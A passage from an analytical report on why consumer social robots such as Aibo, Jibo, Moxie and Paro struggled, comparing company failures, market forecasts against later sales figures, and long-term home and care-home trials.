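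Five months later, on 27 November, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), described the robots as "all sold out and no longer in production". This conflicts with what Sony had said in June about American sales, unless the American stock also ran out between June and November. The reporter, writing from Tokyo, may instead have mistaken the end of Japanese sales for the end of all sales. The article does not attribute the claim, and it also reports that Sony did not disclose Aibo's price, which the company had advertised for years. The end of sales in Japan is well established. The end of production is plausible, since a factory line for American buyers alone would be hard to justify, but Sony would need to confirm it.

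The Associated Press article was mainly about what happens to Aibos whose owners have to part with them. Since 2023 Sony has taken these robots back, repaired them and placed them in hospitals and other facilities. A doctor at a hospital in Kawasaki, outside Tokyo, said reluctant children let him examine them because of Aibo. After Sony announced the end of Japanese sales, one fan wrote on X that they had been "in a daze ever since".

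Aibo has few owners, though they can be deeply attached to their robots. Japan had about 47 million households in 2000, so even if each of the first 150,000 Aibos had gone to a different Japanese home, they would have reached only about 0.3% of households. Sales never grew rapidly in the 27 years after the first launch. Of the robots in this section, Aibo offers the best evidence on whether adoption is coming "late" or "never", and it seems that very few households will ever buy a robot dog at this price.

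### The cases side by side

| Robot | Funding | Price | Launch | Units sold | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo | $73 million in venture capital, $3.7 million from the crowd | $899 | 2017 | – | Company closed, 2018 |
| Kuri | Bosch | $700 | none | 0 | Cancelled, 2018 |
| Cozmo and Vector | over $180 million | about $250 | 2016 and 2018 | "strong sales" | Company closed, 2019 |
| Moxie | – | $1,500, later $799 | 2020 | – | Company closed, 2024 |
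| Astro | Amazon | $1,000 | 2021 | – | Unclear |
| Ballie | Samsung | – | none | 0 | Shelved, 2026 |
| Aibo, first series | Sony | – | 1999 | over 150,000 | Withdrawn, 2006 |
| Aibo, ERS-1000 | Sony | 198,000 yen | 2018 | 20,000 in six months | Japanese sales ending, 2026 |

A dash marks a figure with no firm source. The table has no column for retention after a year or two, the most important measure for this report, because none of these makers is known to have published a figure.

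Kuri and Ballie drew crowds at trade fairs but never went on sale, so they are evidence about development costs and companies' willingness to take risks, not about demand. Jibo did go on sale, but so late and at such a high price that its failure can't show how a cheaper Jibo released on time would have done. Anki is the closest to that test. Its robots were cheap, available in shops and sold well, but the company still closed, though its customers may have been happy.

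Aibo differs from the other robots because its owner, Sony, could keep selling a product with a small market. Sony sold more than 150,000 robot dogs in about seven years, stopped for twelve, and then started again. A start-up with $73 million of venture capital has to grow quickly or close. If Jibo had sold at the same rate as Aibo, it might well have failed anyway, and writers would now cite its failure as evidence that nobody wanted a robot at home.

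### How the servers ended the product

Unlike a vacuum cleaner, which keeps working after its maker goes bankrupt, Jibo and Moxie depended on computers that their makers had to keep running. Embodied describes on its website part of how Moxie held a conversation. A cloud service processed a recording of the child's speech and sent a transcript back to the robot so that it could respond. If the service was off, the conversation stopped there, even though the motors, screen and microphone still worked.

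This arrangement is financially awkward for the company if the customer pays only once. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a company earns $240 on each robot after manufacturing costs, and that the servers cost $5 a month per robot in use. Each sale then pays for four years of service. With 10,000 robots in use, the server bill is $50,000 a month, and the company needs about 210 new sales every month to cover it. The bill stays the same when sales slow down. The owners who use their robots most also cost the company most, because an unused robot sends nothing to the cloud. A subscription solves this problem, as long as people renew it. Aibo's owners pay for their online plan after any period included in the price, which may be one reason Sony can promise to keep the service going after it stops selling the robot in Japan.

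In March 2019, Jibo robots across the United States and Canada played a message announcing that their servers would soon shut down, without giving a date. The robots said, "I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together," and then danced. Owners were luckier than they expected, but only because a buyer turned up. The Japanese-owned firm NTT Disruption bought Jibo in 2020, and Gizmodo found that the robot still worked in 2021. Digital Dream Labs also bought Anki's assets in 2020 and announced that it would revive the robots.

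Embodied could no longer pay for Moxie's servers. Parents looked online for ways to keep the robot working, and one hoped that the company would "give us a couple days to say goodbye". Many of the children had autism or similar conditions, so a sudden shutdown was especially hard on the people Embodied had designed the robot for.

Support can also last longer. Sony provided customer support for the first Aibos until 2013, seven years after it stopped making them. After that, owners held funerals for broken robot dogs at Buddhist temples.

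Server shutdowns also make retention hard to measure. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that an outside event ends the observation before the outcome being measured has occurred. If a child talked to Moxie every day until the service ended, nobody can say whether that child would have lost interest a month later or kept going for years. Counting all such owners as having quit makes the robot look worse than it was, while counting everyone who still owned one as loyal makes it look better, since many had probably stopped using it already. Researchers could use the company's server logs to check who was still active at the shutdown, but such records tend to disappear in a bankruptcy.

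### How much a few case histories can support

If Astro counts as a failure, none of the six makers here other than Sony built a lasting product. If every new home robot has the same chance p of lasting success, the probability that all six fail is (1 − p)⁶, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 39%. Two of the six never sold a robot, and for the four that did, the corresponding limit is about 53%. The count alone is therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to about one half. These cases also aren't a random sample, because they are famous for having failed, often after a lot of publicity.

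Gizmodo's article, published the week Astro launched, predicted that the robot was doomed, based on a list of earlier robots in "the trashpile of failed consumer electronics". The prediction has held up fairly well. But a list of only failures would support the same prediction for any robot, and this one included Aibo, which Sony kept selling in Japan for almost five more years.

Most of the explanations also come from people with a stake in the answer. Hoffman discloses that Breazeal supervised his doctorate and that his own social robotics start-up closed after two years. He compares Jibo, Kuri and Cozmo with the Newton, an Apple handheld computer that failed in the 1990s and prepared the way for the smartphone, and draws lessons about how the next generation could succeed. Meekins, who had given up on building home robots and was running a company that sold cloud services to robot makers,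 concluded that home robots could do too little for their price. Both men know the field well, but the lessons they drew from Jibo were roughly those their own careers had already taught them.

These explanations were all written after the event, when the mistakes are easy to see. The delays, the price and the missing wheels were just as visible when Time gave Jibo its award. Tom Eisenmann, a Harvard Business School professor who took part in a post-mortem of Jibo for InnoLead, spent several years researching why start-ups fail because he had realised he couldn't explain it. His book *Why Startups Fail* sorts the great majority of failures into six patterns. With that many patterns and only six makers to explain, it is easy to find one that fits each maker.

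## Published sales forecasts, checked against results

Between 2015 and 2019, several organisations published robot sales forecasts that gave figures for specific years, and nearly all of those years have now passed. Unlike most explanations of why home robots failed, these forecasts were made before the outcome was known.

A sales forecast can be wrong about the number of units, the date or the kind of buyer. Even if it gets all three right, the buyers may leave the robot unused, and later sales figures wouldn't show that.

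### TrendForce on Pepper

In September 2015, three months after Pepper went on sale, the market research firm TrendForce estimated that SoftBank would sell or rent 27,000 Peppers by 2018. It expected almost 90% of the customers to be ordinary consumers.

TrendForce's forecast of 27,000 Peppers by the end of 2018 was a decent guess at the volume. Foxconn made that many, but customers took fewer. Aldebaran counts 17,000 sold, and the higher estimate is 21,000 by mid-2021, so the forecast was 29% to 59% too high, or less if those counts leave out rentals. TrendForce had also allowed for a slowdown, since its forecast works out at about 630 a month and SoftBank was selling batches of 1,000 a month at the time.

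The forecast of who would buy was much worse. TrendForce's forecast implied about 24,000 consumer buyers, almost 90% of 27,000. Excluding unsold stock and gifts, SoftBank had only about 23,000 Peppers to place, and it wanted thousands of those for its own phone shops. TrendForce would therefore have been wrong about households even if no other business had rented a Pepper. SoftBank soon had to rely on businesses, although it never published the split between business and household customers.

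TrendForce mentioned growing demand from shops and banks, and the business version of Pepper due in October, but treated them as an addition to a household product. Total sales mattered most to Foxconn, which had to staff a factory, but the forecast would have badly misled a developer writing games for families with a Pepper.

### Why a sold-out batch is weak evidence

TrendForce's main evidence was that the first 1,000 robots sold out in under a minute. It concluded that humanoid robots had "successfully entered the general Japanese consumer market". But when a company sells in batches of fixed size,

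**sales = the smaller of the batch size and the number of people waiting to buy**

As long as each batch is smaller than the number of people waiting to buy, sales don't show how many are waiting. Suppose that 8,000 people want a Pepper and nobody else ever will. SoftBank offers 1,000 a month, and everyone still waiting logs on when the sale opens. The robot sells out within a minute each month for eight months, and in the ninth month nobody buys one. After seven months, when Masayoshi Son was boasting about the sales, the record would look the same whether 8,000 people wanted the robot or 8 million.

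Factory capacity doesn't obviously explain the small batches either. TrendForce reported that the plant had doubled its output from five robots an hour to ten, so a batch of 1,000 would take about 100 hours. Foxconn planned to raise its assembly staff from 700 to 1,000 and its output to 15 robots an hour, fast enough to build all 27,000 in 1,800 hours, or 45 weeks of single shifts. TrendForce described Foxconn as under immense pressure to meet demand, but TrendForce's own forecast implied that the plant would be idle most of the time.

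SoftBank could have learned more by counting the different people it turned away, or by enlarging the batches until one failed to sell out.

### Juniper on households and on social robots

Juniper Research, a British firm, was more sceptical. Its *Robots to Reside in more than 1 in 10 American Households* (2015) forecast that over 10% of American households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from under 4%. According to Crowe (2015), in *13% of US Households to Own Consumer Robots by 2020*, the firm defined a consumer robot as an autonomous, mobile, reprogrammable machine that perceives its surroundings to some extent and reacts to them. That definition includes robot vacuums but arguably excludes Jibo, which could not move from place to place.

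Juniper's forecast was right because of robot vacuums. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, estimated that 19 million American households, or 14 to 15%, had a robot vacuum at the end of 2020 (iRobot's *Investor Presentation* (2021)). Its estimate for a year earlier was 12 to 13% (iRobot's *Investor Presentation* (2020)). iRobot had an interest in showing investors a healthy market, but Interpret's *Robot vacuum cleaners are still mostly for the early adopter tech crowd* reports a similar figure from a survey in about 2021, in which 14% of American consumers owned one.

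The market research firm Parks Associates made almost the same forecast in June 2015, but started from a higher estimate of current ownership. Its *11% of U.S. broadband households will have a robotic vacuum cleaner* puts ownership at over 6% of homes with broadband, rising to over 11% by 2020. Even if only three quarters of homes had broadband, 6% of them would be 4.5% of all homes, already more than Juniper's figure for all consumer robots. Both firms were right about 2020 even though at least one was wrong about 2015, which is possible because a forecast that starts too low can make up the difference by overestimating growth.

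Parks also gave a much lower figure, 5 to 6% of broadband homes, in its undated article *A Home Robot Could Be Amazon's Next Gamble*. That figure is hard to use because the same article says 11 to 12% of broadband homes own both a robot cleaner and a smart speaker, and the share that owns both can't be larger than the share that owns a robot cleaner.

In February 2017, Juniper Research repeated its household forecast in *Robot Housekeepers to Reside in More Than 1 in 10 American Households* (2017) and predicted that suppliers would ship 48 million units worldwide in 2020, up from 15.7 million in 2017. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) later counted almost 18.5 million domestic robots sold in 2020 (*Service Robots Hit Double Digit Growth Worldwide*, 2021), so Juniper's figure was about 2.6 times the IFR's count. The household forecast was easier to get right because ownership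 builds up over many years and "over 1 in 10" has no upper limit. One year's shipments depend heavily on the growth rate, and Juniper expected shipments to triple in three years.

Juniper had little faith in social robots. In 2015 it wrote that the technology of the time heavily limited Pepper. In 2017, seven months before the first Jibo shipped, its analyst Steffen Sorrell called social robots "little more than expensive smart home speakers". Many of the robots cost over five times as much as Amazon's Echo speaker, and Juniper did not expect them to gain traction until 2021.

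Juniper was right that social robots would not catch on before 2021, but too optimistic if it meant that they would start to do so that year. ABI Research's *Consumer Robotics Shipments by Product Type* (2026) still describes personal and social robots as niche and forecasts that suppliers will ship fewer than 3 million of them in 2030. Juniper's full report covered 2017 to 2021, so it put the robots' arrival in its final forecast year. Juniper also thought that software for recognising and expressing emotion would make the robots worth their price. SoftBank had been advertising such software since 2014.

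### Market totals and what they count

In December 2015, ABI Research (2015) published one of the largest forecasts, predicting 165 million consumer robots and $17 billion of revenue in 2025, up from 33 million robots and $3.5 billion in 2015. It later estimated the 2025 total at 68 million robots in *Consumer Robotics Shipments by Product Type* (2025) and at 81 million in the 2026 edition. The 2015 forecast for robots therefore looks at least twice the actual number.

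But the 2015 total included consumer drones, which ABI expected to make up more than half of shipments by 2021. The 2025 edition has only three segments: home and lawn care, toys, and personal or social robots. If ABI expected drones to keep more than half of the market until 2025, its forecast for everything else was below 82.5 million. That forecast could be close to the 81 million or well under it, so the accuracy of the total can't be judged. ABI's two estimates for the same year also differ by 19%, and the accuracy of any forecast for 2025 can't be judged more precisely than that.

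Revenue figures are also inconsistent. For 2020, IFR put consumer robot sales at $4.4 billion, while ABI Research's *Pandemic Lockdowns Boost Consumer Robotics Market to US$10 Billion in 2020 Revenues* gives $10.4 billion.

One partial remedy is to compare a forecast with the statistics that best match its starting figure. For example, *Consumer Robot Shipments Will Surpass 65 Million Units Annually by 2025* (2019), from the research firm Tractica, forecast growth from 15.4 million consumer robots in 2018 to 65.8 million in 2025. IFR counted 16.3 million for 2018, so the two were probably counting similar things. IFR's figure for 2025 is almost 34.2 million, about half of Tractica's forecast. The forecast would have been almost exactly right if judged by ABI's figure of 68 million.

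Even the IFR's figures are an imperfect match. Its 2018 total included 4.1 million entertainment robots, but in 2024 it counted only about 600,000 robots of all non-domestic kinds. The IFR has probably stopped counting most toys, since ABI still finds that they make up more than half of the market. Tractica's forecast was likely too high, but it is uncertain by how much.

IFR's own forecasts were wrong in both directions. In 2016 it expected about 42 million personal and domestic robots to be sold from 2016 to 2019 (Tobe, 2016, *IFR’s two reports for 2015 show double-digit growth for remainder of decade*). That was too low, since its later reports imply sales of about 44 million for 2017 to 2019 alone.

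Three years later, after sales had risen 59% in a year, IFR expected growth of about 40% a year. In *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019), it forecast sales of 30.4 million household robots in 2020, 42.7 million in 2021 and 61.1 million in 2022. Suppliers sold almost 19 million in 2021 (Robotics 24/7, *IFR World Report Found Service Robot Sales Increased 37% in 2021*), less than half the forecast.

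Part of the error in the 2019 forecast is clerical. The forecast table starts from 16.3 million household robots in 2018, but that total includes toys, and the text gives 12.2 million without them. Scaling the forecast down to start from 12.2 million gives about 32 million for 2021, which is still far too high. These comparisons all use figures from different IFR reports, and changes in the sample between reports could explain a gap of 10 or 20%, but probably not one this large.

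For robots closer to companions, the International Federation of Robotics expected sales of 37,500 eldercare and therapy robots from 2016 to 2019, or over 9,000 a year, and a substantial increase in the following decade. In 2024, it recorded 536 sales of robots for care at home. Its categories have changed since then, and therapy robots may now count as medical, but there is no sign of the predicted increase.

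### ABI's forecasts for social robots

ABI covered social robots repeatedly. In 2015 it expected personal robots to overtake toys in revenue by 2025. It also listed Jibo among the companies leading their segments, almost two years before Jibo delivered a robot.

ABI Research's *Homecare Robotics and APAC Push Consumer Robotics Market to 100 Million shipments* (May 2018) forecast shipments of 100 million consumer robots and revenue of $23 billion by 2026. Personal and social robots were to bring in 21.3% of that revenue, about $4.9 billion, up from almost nothing. The analyst, Rian Whitton, wrote about Nikkei's survey of Pepper customers later that year.

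The forecast total may prove fairly accurate. At the 10.3% annual growth ABI now expects, its figure of 81 million for 2025 would rise to about 89 million in 2026. The share forecast for social robots looks far too high. ABI no longer expects sales of 3 million by 2030, and even at that number, the robots would have to cost more than $1,600 each to bring in $4.9 billion.

In early 2021, ABI predicted that the greatest effect of 2020 on consumer robots would likely be wider acceptance of social robots, because isolated old people and children would value them. By 2026 it was calling social robots niche. In each of its earlier forecasts, ABI had expected their rapid growth to be some years away.

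### A robot in every home

*A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007) compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s, which is why Bill Gates is often associated with the prediction in its title. He gave no date of his own and wrote that nobody could say with certainty "when—or even if" robotics would reach critical mass. He also expected robots to play an important role as companions for the elderly. A caption to the article predicted that more domestic robots would be devices for specific household tasks than humanlike machines, and that prediction has held up well.

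The dates in his essay come from others, including South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication, which he wrote hoped for a robot in every home by 2013. Six months earlier, UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) had given the year as 2020. The ministry was planning a trial in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens, with wheeled robots that would clean, read to children and identify visitors, at $1,000 to $2,000 each. South Korea had about 21 million households in 2020, more than the number of domestic robots IFR counted as sold worldwide that year, so the ministry almost certainly missed even the later date. It was setting a target rather than making a forecast, though, and a government may set a target it doesn't expect to reach.

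Japan's Mitsubishi Research Institute forecast that each household would have at least one robot by 2020, according to a 2003 Korea Herald article that survives as a copy on a blog. The same article gives three forecasts of the service robot market in 2010: $20 billion from a Japanese industry body, $24.3 billion from IFR and $70 billion from South Korea's commerce ministry. Tobe's article cites later IFR figures showing that professional and personal service robots together brought in $6.8 billion in 2015, five years after the year those forecasts covered.

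Gates also cited a Japanese Robot Association forecast that the personal robot market would exceed $50 billion a year by 2025. To reach that from ABI's $10.4 billion in 2020, sales would have had to grow by about 37% a year. The association put the market at about $5 billion when Gates was writing, which is more than IFR found in 2020, so the association must have counted a broader category.

In 2015, Sorrell compared consumer robots to the PC in the late 1970s, much as Gates had. Both men used a reference class with one member, the PC, which people remember because it succeeded.

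### The scores

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, 2015: 27,000 Peppers by 2018 | 17,000 to 21,000 sold in total | Somewhat high | Volume |
| TrendForce, 2015: almost 90% consumers | SoftBank turned to businesses | Wrong | Buyer |
| Juniper Research, 2015: over 10% of US households by 2020 | 14 to 15%, counting only vacuums | Right | None |
| Juniper Research, 2017: 48 million units in 2020 | 18.5 million | 2.6 times too high | Volume |
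| Juniper Research, 2017: social robots gain traction from 2021 | Still niche in 2026 | Right to expect a delay, but too short a one | Date |
| ABI Research, 2015: 165 million units in 2025 | 68 to 81 million, without drones | No fair score | Definition |
| ABI Research, 2018: social robots earn 21.3% of revenue in 2026 | Still niche in 2026 | Probably far too high | Volume |
| Tobe, 2016, for IFR: 42 million units, 2016 to 2019 | About 44 million in 2017 to 2019 alone | Too low | Volume |
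| IFR, 2019: 42.7 million household robots in 2021 | 19 million | 2.2 times too high | Volume |
| Tractica, 2019: 65.8 million units in 2025 | 34.2 million | Probably too high | Volume |
| The Korea Herald, 2003, for IFR: $24.3 billion in 2010 | $6.8 billion in 2015 | Far too high | Volume and date |

These forecasters predicted shipments, revenue or ownership. None predicted how much people would use the robots, so their forecasts can't be checked against use. Even iRobot, whose robots connect to the internet, reported 11 million "connected customers" to investors, which it defined as people who had registered to receive its messages. That figure doesn't show how many of them still used their vacuums.

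### Who makes the forecasts and who pays

ABI, Juniper and Tractica sell their research to companies that make robots, supply parts or are considering entering the market. Their press releases give away some of the findings. Juniper also offered a free white paper alongside its full report, and Tractica offered a free summary. IFR sells reports too, and its 316-page review of service robots in 2014, with projections to 2018, cost $675, according to The Robot Report. Robot makers that take part in IFR's annual survey receive the results free.

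Firms that sell market reports have a reason to forecast a large market, since few customers need a long report on a market that will stay small. Governments and founders have similar motives. South Korea's ministry was promoting an industry, and Gates was presenting Microsoft's new software for robot developers. Juniper had the same incentive as its competitors but still told its customers that social robots weren't worth the money, so the incentive doesn't always lead to an optimistic forecast.

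Customers pay for forecasts before the outcome is known, and few would pay for a review of old ones. Forecasting firms mostly review their own successes. In its 2015 release, ABI reminded readers that it had correctly predicted the rise of consumer drones in 2012. Its 2018 release lists iRobot's revenue as $2.93 billion in 2016 and $3.69 billion in 2017, but iRobot reported $656 million and $884 million. The 2.93 and 3.69 may be millions of robots sold. An analyst could have corrected the revenue figures from public filings.

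### How much a handful of forecasts can prove

Of the seven clear volume errors in the table, six were overestimates and one was an underestimate. If the two were equally likely, six or more of seven errors would be overestimates about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of optimism, and it is weaker still because the forecasts overlap in years, products and authors.

The sample is also biased. A firm is more likely to issue a press release about a striking number, and journalists are more likely to repeat it. Some of the older forecasts survive only because somebody quoted or copied them. Estimating how often technology forecasters in general are right would require a list of forecasts compiled without regard to how they turned out, with definitions and the tolerance for error fixed in advance. Judged against IFR's count, for example, Tractica's forecast would be correct if the tolerance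 were a factor of two but wrong if it were 25%.

Forecasters should also have to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that sales will stay the same. In 2017, that rule would have given a forecast of 15.7 million robots for 2020, 15% below the actual figure, while Juniper's forecast was 159% above it. The rule was also more accurate than IFR's 2019 forecast for 2021, but clearly less accurate than IFR's 2016 forecast and slightly less accurate than Tractica's. Overall, these four professional forecasts did no better than assuming no growth, even though sales did grow.

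## Trials in homes, care homes and public places

Some researchers have left robots with people for weeks or months, then asked how they used them. Most of these trials are small, and the users rarely had to pay, but the trials come closer than sales figures to measuring retention.

### Six months with a robot rabbit

In October 2012, well before SoftBank announced Pepper, Maartje de Graaf and two colleagues in the Netherlands began placing 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. The robot was Karotz, a 30-centimetre rabbit with movable ears and a light in its belly. It read out the news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and said random phrases meant to make it seem more alive. Users could install other functions. Karotz did not speak Dutch, so participants needed some English or German.

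De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) report in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology in domestic environments* that the number of participants fell steadily from the 21 who had agreed to repeated interviews.

| Time since the robot arrived | Participants interviewed |
|---|---|
| Day of arrival | 21 |
| 2 weeks | 18 |
| 1 month | 17 |
| 2 months | 13 |
| 6 months | 7 |

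Seven of the 21 participants were still giving interviews after six months. Others could have stopped giving interviews but kept using the rabbit, so this isn't quite a retention rate. But de Graaf and colleagues write that some participants stopped using it before the end, and that the "rejecters" had left by the two-month interviews. Treated as a retention rate, seven out of 21 has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 55%.

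When participants left matters more than how many left. After one month, most participants said the novelty had begun to fade, and after two months it had gone completely. Yet 17 of the 21 were still taking part after one month, and 10 of the 14 who left did so after that. A one-month trial would therefore have measured retention at 81%.

De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk's *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), an earlier paper on the same 70 robots, reports that users' ratings of the robot dropped at first and rose again after longer use. The researchers attribute the rise to the mere-exposure effect, a tendency to like things more as they become familiar. But the average could also rise because users who disliked the robot dropped out. Suppose 14 users rate the robot 4 out of 10 and seven rate it 8. The average is 5.3, but once the 14 have left it is 8, although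 nobody has changed their mind. Only a comparison limited to people who stayed throughout would rule this out.

The team also collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning the robot. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017) concludes that people will keep using a robot only if it is enjoyable and easy to use in the short term and useful in the longer term. However, most of the participants who discussed the robot's benefits after six months valued its company more than its usefulness, perhaps because those who wanted a useful device had already given up on it. Even one of the seven who stayed, a student, called the rabbit a toy and said "at a certain point it becomes boring".

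### Vector in Vienna

Astrid Weiss, a researcher at the Vienna University of Technology, ran a similar study with a robot from the generation that failed commercially. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) supported the project with a grant of €248,504 from 2018 to 2022. Weiss had planned to use Buddy, a companion robot from Blue Frog Robotics, but instead gave Anki's Vector to eight households in Vienna for seven months. The grant also paid for other research, but at about €31,000 per household, it helps explain why long home studies are rare and small.

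The households came from different social backgrounds but were generally comfortable with technology. According to Pressetext's *Social robots do not deliver what they advertise*, they tried the robot out and showed it to other people, but after a few weeks most no longer used it. Weiss writes in the final report to FWF that the households did not make Vector a lasting part of their daily lives. They saw little practical benefit in it, and it became less fun and less socially rewarding.

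The fourth of the six planned visits fell in March 2020, during Austria's first Covid lockdown, so Weiss could check whether people had just been too busy for a companion. The households now had more time at home and presumably more need of company. They found some new uses for Vector, but their overall engagement did not increase. This is some evidence that being busy wasn't the only reason, but the early enthusiasm had already worn off by then, so it doesn't show how people would have treated a robot that arrived at the start of a lockdown. The timing of the visits implies that Anki had closed before the trial began, so the households had little reason to expect new functions.

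A sample of eight households can rule out only a high success rate. If 31% of all households would make lasting use of a Vector, a random sample of eight would still include none of them about one time in 20. A product that 31% of households used would be a huge success. The Vienna result is more convincing alongside the Karotz study, which used a different robot in a different country and also lost most of its participants.

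Weiss concludes that a companion robot needs some practical use, because enjoyment and company alone don't seem to be enough. De Graaf reaches a similar conclusion.

### Why a short session can't detect the novelty effect

The novelty effect is a change over time, so nobody can observe it at a single moment. A simple model of it is

**u(t) = L + N × e^(−t/τ)**

Here u(t) is the minutes of use per week, t weeks after the robot arrives. L is the use that will last, N is the initial extra use that comes from novelty, and τ is the number of weeks it takes for the extra use to fall to about 37% of its starting value. In a laboratory session t is zero, so the researcher observes only the sum L + N.

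Suppose that τ is four weeks and that people start by using each of two hypothetical robots for 60 minutes a week. Use of the first eventually settles at 50 minutes a week, while use of the second falls towards zero.

| Weeks since arrival | Mostly lasting interest | Only novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 58 | 47 |
| 4 | 54 | 22 |
| 12 | 50 | 3 |
| 26 | 50 | 0 |

The difference after one week is 11 minutes, which a researcher could easily miss in a handful of households, but after three months it would be obvious. The model has three unknowns, so estimating them requires measurements at three or more different times. The model leaves out people who grow fonder of a robot as they learn to use it.

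A control group doesn't rule out the effect of novelty either. People may spend longer with a robot than with a computer just because the robot is newer to them, as may have happened with Breazeal's diet coach.

Longer trials with children show the same decline as the home studies. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes two older examples. In a nine-week trial at an elementary school, children chose to play with a humanoid robot less and less often, though by the eighth week they treated it as a normal member of the class. In a playroom for toddlers, a robot was no longer the centre of attention after about two months, and some children ignored it.

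Across these trials, novelty took between a few weeks and two months to wear off, so any shorter trial largely measures novelty. Short trials are still common. For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers left a reminder robot with eight families for about four days and paid each family $50. Four days is long enough to find out whether the robot picks a good moment for a reminder, which was the point of the trial, but too short to find out whether the family would still want it months later.

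Robot vacuums make a useful comparison with social robots. *Robots in the Wild* (2009) described a field study of 30 households that had never owned a robotic appliance, and noted that few long studies of home robots had been published. Zhao and McEwen report that families in a six-month study of 30 households with a Roomba named the machine, treated it rather like a pet and picked up clutter to help it. Families could enjoy a vacuum as a novelty too, but they still had a cleaner floor after the novelty wore off.

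### How being in a study changes use

People in a trial know that a researcher is coming back. In one of the better recent results, *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) reports that seven of ten families had worked a robot naturally into their daily routines. The researchers required no minimum level of use, but they acknowledge that some parents may have pushed their children to do the activities every day because it was a study. A family that buys a robot doesn't have that reason to keep using it.

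Guilt may have a similar effect. In *Mixed-method long-term robot usage*, older adults had robots at home for between one month and a year. The researchers list guilt, unmet expectations and whether the robot took the initiative among the things that affected how much people used the robots.

Families may also keep a robot they no longer use for its original purpose. In 2021, 20 families with a child aged three to six hosted a robot reading companion for several months. Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 of those families in 2025, when the children were seven to ten and had outgrown its lessons, and found that 18 still had the robot. Many families still charged it and switched it on, sometimes to play music. Others kept it as a memento of the child's early years, or passed it on with some ceremony.

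A survey of ownership alone would have put retention at 95% after four years, far above any other figure in this section. A parent may be happy to keep a robot that nobody uses, but an unused robot doesn't teach anyone to read, and its owner is unlikely to pay a subscription for it.

### Paro against a plush toy

The most rigorous evidence comes from care homes. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of Paro, a robotic baby seal, with 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes in South-East Queensland, Australia, between June 2014 and May 2015. A computer assigned whole homes, not individual residents, to one of three groups, so residents were unlikely to come across another group's robot. Nine homes got Paro, ten got a plush toy, and nine continued with their usual care.

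The plush toy was a Paro with its robotic functions disabled, so the comparison separates the effect of the robotics from the effect of having something soft to hold. Few trials of social robots do this.

On three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave each resident the seal, left, and came back 15 minutes later to collect it. Researchers coded video of the residents' behaviour, and care staff filled in a standard questionnaire about agitation. The table shows the differences after ten weeks, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a difference of about 0.2 is small and one of about 0.6 is medium.

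| Outcome | Paro vs plush toy | Paro vs usual care | Plush toy vs usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | – | – |
| Talking to or about it | 0.29 | – | – |
| Pleasure | none | 0.20 | none |
| Neutral expression | none | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Less agitation, on video | none | 0.12 | none |
| Agitation, rated by staff | none | none | none |

"None" means no statistically significant difference, and a dash means that the comparison was impossible because residents in usual care had no seal.

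Paro clearly held residents' attention better than the toy, but its effects on mood and agitation were small. Moyle and colleagues found no significant difference in agitation when they compared Paro directly with the toy, although only Paro reduced agitation observed on video compared with usual care.

The video also measures agitation in the minutes around a session, while the staff questionnaire covers the previous two weeks. A resident who is calmer for 15 minutes with the seal and then as agitated as before would produce this combination of results.

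The trial also offers some evidence against a novelty effect. Paro held residents' gaze better than the toy did, by 0.59 standard deviations in week 1, 0.60 in week 5 and 0.68 in week 10. But most of these residents had severe memory problems, and Paro may have seemed new each time to those who had forgotten the last visit. The result may therefore apply to dementia care but not to family homes.

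The trial did not measure adoption, because somebody else brought the robot to residents on a fixed schedule. Residents in the Paro group received an average of 25.8 of the 30 planned sessions, and they had to agree to each one. In an ordinary care home, the staff would have to bring the robot. If fetching, introducing, collecting and cleaning it took five minutes per session (an invented figure), 30 sessions would take two and a half hours of staff time per resident.

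Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the trial, so neither Paro's maker nor a care company paid for it. This makes the modest results more credible than a maker's own figures would be.

### What a care home would be buying

A cost analysis of the Paro trial, *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal*, estimates that Paro cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the plush toy $37.26 more. Each point of improvement on the agitation questionnaire cost $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the toy. The analysis concludes that the toy was marginally better value, but in practice the two are about equal, since neither group's improvement was statistically significant. Both were much cheaper than published estimates for group activities.

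The price per robot is a bigger obstacle. Paro costs about £5,000, and *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* gives this as the reason so few homes use it outside research. Older people in Britain seem to prefer the Joy for All robot cats and dogs, which are cheaper and already in wide use, though researchers have studied them much less than Paro.

Other trials of Paro have had more favourable results. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of devices meant to help both people in care and the staff who look after them, counts seven studies that found significant benefits for well-being from Paro. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review limited to randomised trials, found that social robots made no difference on many measures and that people with robots did worse on some. It also describes a further analysis of the Queensland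 data, in which residents with little agitation at the start engaged most with Paro. A care home that buys Paro to calm its most agitated residents may therefore find that it works better for calmer residents.

Funders have put substantial research money into care robots. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) lists 20 research projects from 2008 to 2021, and the budgets of 14 of them total €61.8 million. Universities and research institutes coordinated at least ten of the 20. The list excludes robots meant purely for company, but many of the robots on it also talked, with touch screens, reminders and eyes that displayed emotions. Khaksar and colleagues find that these projects strongly emphasised robots as commercial products. But a project with a fixed grant and an end date can produce a working prototype without finding a customer, so its budget reflects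 funders' hopes rather than demand from care homes.

### Getting permission in public places

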